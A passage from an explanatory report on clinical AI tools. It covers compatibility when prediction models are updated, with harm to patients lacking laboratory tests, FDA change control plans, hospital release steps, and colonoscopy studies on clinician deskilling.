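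The researchers tested this on records from 8,577 intensive care patients, predicting who would die in the hospital. They built the old model from 1,000 patients and the updates from 5,000, compared them on the rest, and repeated the process 40 times. With α at 0.5, average rank-based compatibility was 0.966, compared with 0.947 for ordinary updates, a gain of 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035). On average, these updates reversed 3.4% of the pairs that the old model had ordered correctly, compared with 5.3% for ordinary updates.

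The AUROC was 0.009 lower with the compatibility penalty. This difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 0.030, which would matter. Of the 121 combinations of settings the researchers tried, 57 significantly improved compatibility without a significant loss of AUROC. A developer would need to try several settings and check both compatibility and AUROC.

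Developers can also fit an update to each user's history. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, found that this improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users. In a hospital, however, two clinicians could see different risk estimates for the same patient.

### When an update adds data that only some patients have

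A good average compatibility score can hide harm to one group of patients. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to patients without laboratory tests when a developer adds test results to a model.

The researchers simulated the update on 78,475 emergency department visits at a US academic hospital. The old model predicted admission from triage information and monitored vital signs. They retrained one new version on the same inputs and gave another version laboratory results as well. The model made its prediction three hours after arrival, by which time about 83% of patients had laboratory results. Each version listed the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk. The researchers repeated the experiment on 100,000 visits to a hospital in another US city.

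| Version | First hospital: admitted patients without tests on the list | First hospital: all admitted patients on the list | Second hospital: without tests | Second hospital: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the old inputs | 18.8% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 37.8% |
| Laboratory results added | 4.2% | 38.4% | 4.9% | 40.6% |
| Laboratory results added, separate thresholds | 18.7% | 38.1% | 22.4% | 40.1% |

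Adding laboratory results improved the list overall but removed most of the patients without results. On average, a test set at the first hospital had 889 admitted patients without results. The list included 167 of them after ordinary retraining and 38 after laboratory results were added. It gained about three admitted patients with results for each one without results that it lost.

Untested patients drop down the list because doctors order tests for patients they are worried about. At the first hospital, 91.5% of admitted patients had test results, compared with 76.8% of the others, so the updated model treats missing results as a sign of low risk. When the researchers told the model only whether each patient had results, not the values, the share of admitted patients without tests that the list caught fell from 18.8% to 9.6%. When they instead added random numbers, with no information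 about who had results, the share stayed at 18.7%.

The update also changed the order among untested patients. The model's weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41. Older patients are more likely to have tests, so the laboratory results probably account for some of the risk the model used to predict from age. An untested 80-year-old's age would then add less to her score, and she would have no laboratory results to make up the difference. Models built from decision trees showed little of this reordering, but untested patients still dropped off their lists.

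The lower ranking partly reflects a better estimate of risk. For patients without tests, the retrained version predicted an average admission rate of 33.9% and the updated one 26.7%, while 22.7% were actually admitted. A department that wants to know which patients will need beds should probably accept the new list, but one that uses it to find sick patients whom nobody has assessed has good reason to object, because patients with test results already have a doctor's attention.

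Admission is also partly the doctor's own decision, so the model may be learning doctors' intentions from their orders, as with the lactate tests discussed earlier. An earlier experiment in the same study, which predicted intensive care or death, also found a drop. Among patients without tests who went to intensive care or died, the share caught on a list of the top 5% fell from 30.7% to 22.7%. This drop is much smaller than the one for admission, and it amounts to about two patients, since each test set had only about 24 in this group.

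The compatibility penalty from Ötles and colleagues raised the catch rate for untested admitted patients to only 11.3%. Another version kept all untested patients in their original order but caught only 7.3% of those admitted, because patients with results moved ahead of them. A retrained model can therefore have perfect rank-based compatibility within a group and still move that group down the list.

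Separate thresholds for patients with and without test results worked much better. The researchers reserved the same share of the list for untested patients as those patients had held after ordinary retraining, about 6% at the first hospital, and filled the rest with the highest-risk tested patients. This reversed nearly all of the loss for admissions and most of it for intensive care or death. The share of all admitted patients who were on the first hospital's list fell only slightly, from 38.4% to 38.1%.

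Someone still has to choose the reserved share, and copying the old share preserves any unfairness in it. At the first hospital, the list included 14.2% of untested admitted Black patients after ordinary retraining, but only 11.7% with separate thresholds.

The replication makes the main result convincing, particularly because Siddappa and colleagues wrote down four predictions before training any model on the second hospital's data, and all four held. But the study ran simulations on past records, with no clinicians using the lists, so it measures missed alerts and can't show how many patients would have been harmed.

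### What the FDA lets manufacturers change

When an AI tool counts as a medical device in the United States, its manufacturer can't freely release a retrained model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, changes to a device already on the market generally require a new submission to the FDA. Under a 2022 law, however, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device and, if the FDA authorizes it, make the planned changes without a further submission.

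The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The FDA's December 2024 edition explains in detail which changes may be suitable:

- retraining on new data to improve performance, with the same type of input and the same intended patients;
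- accepting data from other equipment, or making limited additions to the inputs, such as age;
- adapting the tool to a subgroup of its intended patients after retraining on more data from that subgroup.

The tool must keep its intended use. A plan can cover automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals, but *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that such a plan does not allow unrestricted learning or replacement of the model.

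The 2024 text recommends that manufacturers compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one, because small losses could add up unnoticed if they compared it only with the most recent. A manufacturer should not release a change that fails its tests if it can't resolve the failure. It should also explain how the update will affect existing users, tell them about differences in performance and train them where appropriate. The guidance isn't binding, but a significant change that departs from an authorized plan probably requires a new submission.

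Manufacturers propose their own criteria for success, and criteria based only on average accuracy would not detect an incompatible update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. Those checks could detect harm to one of the subgroups but could miss new errors spread across all of them.

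Few tools have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 2023 and 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 had a plan, and that 74% of those plans explained how the manufacturer would notify users. Of the plans that explained this, 70% relied on changes to the labeling or instructions, while only 33% included a message in the tool itself, which a nurse is much more likely to see.

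### A release procedure for hospitals

The six steps below would help prepare a hospital's staff for a new version, which a manufacturer's plan doesn't do. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | What the hospital does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Runs the new version on live data while staff see only the old one | Sensible practice |
| Comparison by patient group | Compares both versions in each group, including patients who lack any newly added data | Simulations at two hospitals |
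| List of changed cases | Reviews patients whom only one version flags | Sensible practice, using the compatibility measures |
| Notice to users | Tells staff which patients the change affects | FDA recommendation |
| Renewed reliance test | Tests staff on cases where the versions disagree | Indirect evidence from the online game |
| A way back | Keeps the old version ready to use | Sensible practice |

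**Silent running and changed cases.** As well as revealing faults in the live data, silent running lets the hospital save both versions' outputs for the same patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 20 of them with sepsis, the old version gave 16 true alerts and 98 false ones. Suppose a new version gives 17 true alerts and 78 false ones:

| | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
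|---|---|---|
| Both versions alert | 13 | 58 |
| Only the old version alerts | 3 | 40 |
| Only the new version alerts | 4 | 20 |
| Neither alerts | 0 | 862 |

The new version is better on both counts, and it keeps 875 of the old version's 898 right answers, for a compatibility of 97%. But among patients with sepsis, it keeps only 13 of 16, or 81%. Because sepsis is rare, the overall score mostly reflects patients who don't have it. The hospital should calculate compatibility separately for patients with and without sepsis, and start its review with the three patients who would lose a correct alert. If all three are young, for example, staff need to know that. With so few cases, such a pattern could easily be due to chance, so the hospital should also check past records.

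A notice about a retrained sepsis model would be more useful if it described how the model's errors had changed, for example that the new version gives fewer false alerts after surgery but misses more sepsis in patients under 40. A nurse who is told only that the model has improved has no reason to change how she works. Staff could also work through a few cases where the old and new versions give different results. None of these studies tested whether such a notice or practice helps.

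When clinicians' reliance on the model is tested again after retraining, the test should include cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, because staff may have stopped checking the model's output in such cases. It should also include cases that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right, because staff may keep dismissing alerts that have become reliable.

None of these studies tested updates on newer and experienced clinicians separately. Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose a task at which nobody could become an expert. Experienced clinicians may be better at spotting the new version's errors, but many will have used the old version for longer and have more to unlearn. A new resident has no habits from the old version but may lack the skill to notice wrong outputs.

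Comparing residents with senior staff would mix the effects of clinical experience with those of habits formed on the old version. A hospital could partly separate them by also testing experienced clinicians who have just arrived from hospitals without the tool. If these newcomers do better than equally skilled colleagues who used the old version, on cases the two versions handle differently, old habits are a likely reason.

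Before the release, the hospital should decide what would make it switch back to the old version, such as a certain number of missed cases in one patient group. It should also keep the old version running silently after the release. If the hospital replaced the old version because of drift, switching back would also bring back the outdated predictions, so fixing the new version or changing its threshold may be safer. Staff also need to be told if the hospital switches back, because some of them will have adapted to the new version.

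## Checking whether clinicians keep their skills

Clinicians have to work without an AI tool when the hospital switches it off or the network fails. Deskilling is a decline in their ability to do this after regular use of the tool. It is mainly a risk for experienced staff, because they already have the skills to lose. For example, a radiologist with 20 years of experience might search mammograms less thoroughly after a few years of looking at the areas the AI marks.

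A resident who has had AI from her first day faces different risks. She may never acquire the skill, or she may learn it wrongly. For example, if a sepsis model often misses cases in young adults, a resident who learns from its alerts may conclude that young adults rarely get sepsis, and take that belief to her next hospital.

A hospital can detect deskilling by comparing clinicians' unaided results with their earlier ones. Trainees have no earlier results, so the hospital has to compare them with trainees who learned without AI, or with a fixed standard. To check whether clinicians have learned wrong lessons from the tool, a supervisor needs to test them on cases where its usual mistakes lead to the wrong answer.

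The direct evidence comes mostly from colonoscopy, and the studies disagree. Sánchez relied on a single study of unaided performance after AI use. That study found a decline, which Sánchez classed as a "signal" that needs confirming. Two studies with more reassuring results were already out by then.

### A decline at four Polish centers

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centers that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. After that, the software was on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they averaged about 28 years of experience.

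| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the launch, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the launch, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so the doctors probably missed mostly small growths.

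The last row of the table makes the decline harder to interpret. A randomized trial of the same software had found a relative increase in detection of about 20%. If the doctors had kept their skills and nothing else had changed, they should have found adenomas in about 34% of examinations with AI. They found them in 25.3%, which is lower than their rate before the launch, though that difference could be due to chance. Something seems to have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off. The doctors may have been inspecting less carefully, but the patients or the working conditions may also have changed.

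Working conditions changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the launch to 1,382 after it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so it can't show whether they were rushing. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because the centers contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations from before the launch, and such even numbers may not reflect their full workload.

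Patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the launch, and the reason for the examination is unknown for 37% of them. How often doctors find polyps can vary greatly with that reason. In the Norwegian study described below, they found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients having follow-up checks and 30% of those who came because of symptoms.

Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. To rule out other gradual changes, Budzyń and colleagues argue that these doctors' skills were unlikely to change over a short period, but the same argument counts against deskilling. A lapse in attention seems more plausible, because doctors who are used to seeing boxes on the screen may search less actively when there are none. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance across colonoscopy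 video when AI was on. Inattention would be no better for patients than a lost skill, but it should be easier to reverse.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation" as another explanation in a letter with the same title as the study it responds to, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors who trust the software to spot polyps may put their effort into exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each finding. That could be a good use of their time while the AI is on, but it would still lower detection when the AI is off.

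In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique concludes that the strongest performers declined the most. Rates fell by 8 and 12 points at the two centers that started highest, compared with 1 and 4 points at the others. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. However, regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

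If the decline is real, it also affects how to interpret trials of AI. Detection with AI was 3 points higher than without it during the same weeks, but 3 points lower than before the launch. A trial that compared only detection with and without AI during those weeks would show an improvement from AI.

### No decline in Norway or Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. Thirteen doctors each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, performing 5,013 colonoscopies in total. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result.

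| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first and last phases. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better. Among the less experienced, three got worse, two got better and two stayed about the same.

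The less experienced group's detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3% mostly because of a change in who did the examinations, not because of lasting improvement. Three of its seven members did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, so the doctors who had found the most polyps from the start did a larger share of the examinations. If every doctor had kept the same detection rate as in the first phase, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%.

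The trial can't rule out a modest decline. The confidence intervals allow for a fall of about 5 points in either group, close to the 6 points in Poland. The less experienced doctors' patients were also older in the last phase (a median of 61 years, compared with 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make polyps easier to find, so they could have hidden some loss of skill.

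Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. This difference would fit a lapse in attention that disappears once doctors know no help is coming. But the results would also differ this way if the Polish decline had nothing to do with AI.

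In the longest study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single center in Japan for three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that they compared more than 4,700 colonoscopies with and without AI, matched for patients' characteristics. Doctors who found adenomas in at least 25% of patients at the start improved in their unaided examinations, while those who started below 25% neither improved nor declined.

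Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and some of the researchers had helped develop the software. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), also points out that doctors found large adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. But cancers are usually hard to overlook, so the gap may instead mean that higher-risk patients had examinations without AI despite the matching, which would make the comparison less reliable.

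| Study | Doctors | Exposure to AI | Unaided detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19, all very experienced | About three months, on some days | Fell by 6 points |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced, 6 experienced | 69 to 312 colonoscopies each | No significant change |
| Okumura and colleagues | Strong and weak detectors, no beginners | Three years, in some examinations | Rose among strong detectors, unchanged among weak ones |

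The editorial also mistakenly says that the decline in Poland was greatest among less experienced doctors, when the Polish study had no inexperienced doctors. The evidence doesn't show that AI causes lasting deskilling, but the Polish result is serious enough that a hospital should check its own staff's skills.

### What trainees learn from AI

Pedersen and colleagues expected the benefit of AI to persist after they removed it, but it didn't. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was pointing them out, but they seem to have learned little that they could use without it. The trial had no comparison group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether these doctors would have improved more that way. They had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before they started, so the results don't apply to complete beginners.

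In a letter published alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the software's marks instead of polyps. Current software doesn't warn a trainee who is moving too fast or leaving part of the bowel lining out of view. They also say that AI has less effect on the detection of serrated polyps, so a trainee who depends on it may never learn to recognize them.

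For other trainees, there are more recommendations than results. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises residents to form their own reading before opening the AI output, and to write a one-line note whenever they overrule the AI or change their reading because of it. After a year, those notes would show where the tool fails in their department. The advice is sensible, but he doesn't report a trial testing whether residents who follow it learn more.

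Medical educators report a similar worry about students. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, published by the Association of American Medical Colleges, Youngjin Cho of the University of Georgia describes students who turn to an AI summary as soon as a question comes up in class. Cho tells them to think first and then check with AI. Rohini Ganjoo of George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed. These teachers' observations don't measure what the students can do later.

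An educator interviewed in another AAMC article argues that a tool that suits a practicing doctor may not suit a trainee. The educator would prefer software that makes trainees give their own answer and then critiques it. This could help trainees learn skills they might otherwise never develop, but an incorrect critique could teach them the wrong lesson, so a supervisor would still need to review some cases.

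### Checks a hospital can run

| Check | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regular unaided sessions | Some patients miss the benefit of AI | No trial of whether they preserve skill |
| Tracking each clinician's unaided results | Many unaided cases | Established in colonoscopy, but too imprecise to detect small declines |
| Unaided tests on stored cases | Staff time and reliable diagnoses | Common in research, but untested as a way to preserve skill |
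| Trainees read first without AI | Extra time per case | Tested for accuracy, but not for long-term learning |

**Unaided sessions.** Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation. Suppose a doctor does 500 colonoscopies a year, 100 of them without AI. In a review of 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. At that difference, the doctor would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients a year than if all 500 colonoscopies used AI. At the 2-point difference in the large study of routine care described earlier, it would be about two fewer. This reduction is easier to accept because the American Gastroenterological Association's 2025 guideline makes no recommendation for or against using AI in colonoscopy.

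The Polish study suggests that unaided sessions may not be enough to maintain skills. After AI was introduced, its doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more than most hospitals would schedule. If AI caused the decline, that practice didn't prevent it. Feedback may matter more than the number of sessions.

A hospital could also group its unaided sessions into blocks of a few weeks. If detection starts low and recovers within the block, the low start is more likely to be due to habit than lost skill. Nobody seems to have tested this.

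**Tracking individuals.** Zhou says a quality program at Stanford reports each doctor's detection rates and inspection times, and works with doctors whose rates are low. Her unit doesn't use AI. A hospital that uses AI should keep separate figures for work with and without it, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend, because a combined figure could stay steady while unaided performance fell.

Okumura and colleagues tracked performance with a running total. If the target is to find an adenoma in 30% of patients, each examination that finds one adds 0.7 and each of the others subtracts 0.3. A doctor on target stays near zero. One who finds adenomas in only 22 of 100 patients ends at −8, eight patients short of the target.

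One doctor's figures are hard to interpret because they vary by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 24%, a hospital would need about 850 unaided examinations by the same doctor before the tool is introduced and 850 after. With 100 in each period, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. Pooling the results of 20 doctors, each with 100 examinations per period, reduces it to about 3 points. The hospital can therefore use pooled results to look for deskilling across a department, and individual results to find doctors with very large declines. It has to collect baseline results before it introduces the tool.

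A hospital can test clinicians' unaided skills on past scans or written cases without withholding AI from any patient, and it can reuse the test set it built to measure over-reliance. For colonoscopy, a test on recorded video would measure whether doctors recognize polyps but not how well they move the camera. Clinicians may also concentrate harder during a test than on a normal day, so a good score is better evidence that they have kept their skills than that they stay attentive in routine work.

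Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, tells AAMC that airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months. He suggests that AI tools could test or coach their users from time to time. Such a feature might cost little once the vendor has built it, but the hospital would need to see the results and decide what happens to someone who fails.

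**First reads by trainees.** In the customized GPT-4 trial described earlier, answering before seeing the AI's output added about a minute per case. The patient still benefits from the AI because the trainee sees its output afterwards. For scans and written diagnoses, a first read therefore has fewer drawbacks than an unaided session. It doesn't work for live colonoscopy, where the doctor would have to inspect the bowel twice.

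Some tasks don't need this protection. In the AMA's *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?*, the educator Lomis recommends asking whether a task that AI might take over teaches residents anything and, if so, whether they could learn it another way.

### What hospitals reported in autumn 2026

Hospitals have started to act on these concerns, mostly through policy. In September, Dyrda (2026) reported in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* that Banner Health, a US hospital system, examines every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Banner's president of academic delivery warned that AI may be weakening clinical skills unnoticed. In October, Diaz (2026) reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals were adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment.

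A review before launch can keep an unsuitable tool away from trainees, but the hospital needs to measure their unaided work to find out what happens to their skills afterwards. Tanner reported in November that Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI isn't there. Poon asked which skills clinicians need to retain.

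### Which skills can safely lapse

Clinicians can probably let some skills fade. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, told the same conference that he had once worried that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery didn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they can handle many of those complications without opening it. Wachter similarly says he can no longer read maps and doesn't miss it.

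Outages alone are a weak reason to preserve clinicians' unaided skills, though the usual argument for doing so is that tools fail. Catherine Menon, another of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre, mentions cyberattacks. Suppose a hospital does 10,000 colonoscopies a year and its software is down for 1% of them. If unaided detection had fallen by 6 percentage points, doctors would find adenomas in about six fewer patients during the outages. Even if AI raised detection by only 2 points the rest of the time, they would find adenomas in about 200 more.

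A better reply is that someone has to catch the tool's errors while it is running. Surgeons can tell whether a keyhole operation is going well without knowing open surgery, but radiologists need to know how to read a mammogram to notice a cancer that the AI left unmarked. In the earlier screening example, a typical reader working without AI would have found about four of the six cancers that the tool missed. A reader who had lost that skill would miss those four too, even with the tool running normally.

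A hospital can take a sample of the tool's real errors and measure how many of them clinicians catch without help. If they catch most of them, the skill is still protecting patients. If even the best clinicians catch almost none, most staff could stop practicing it, but the hospital would still need a few specialists with the skill to establish the right answers for testing and retraining the model.

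How much a doctor can safely rely on AI may differ for each part of a colonoscopy. She might rely on good software to detect a small polyp on the screen, but she still has to bring the whole bowel lining into view herself.
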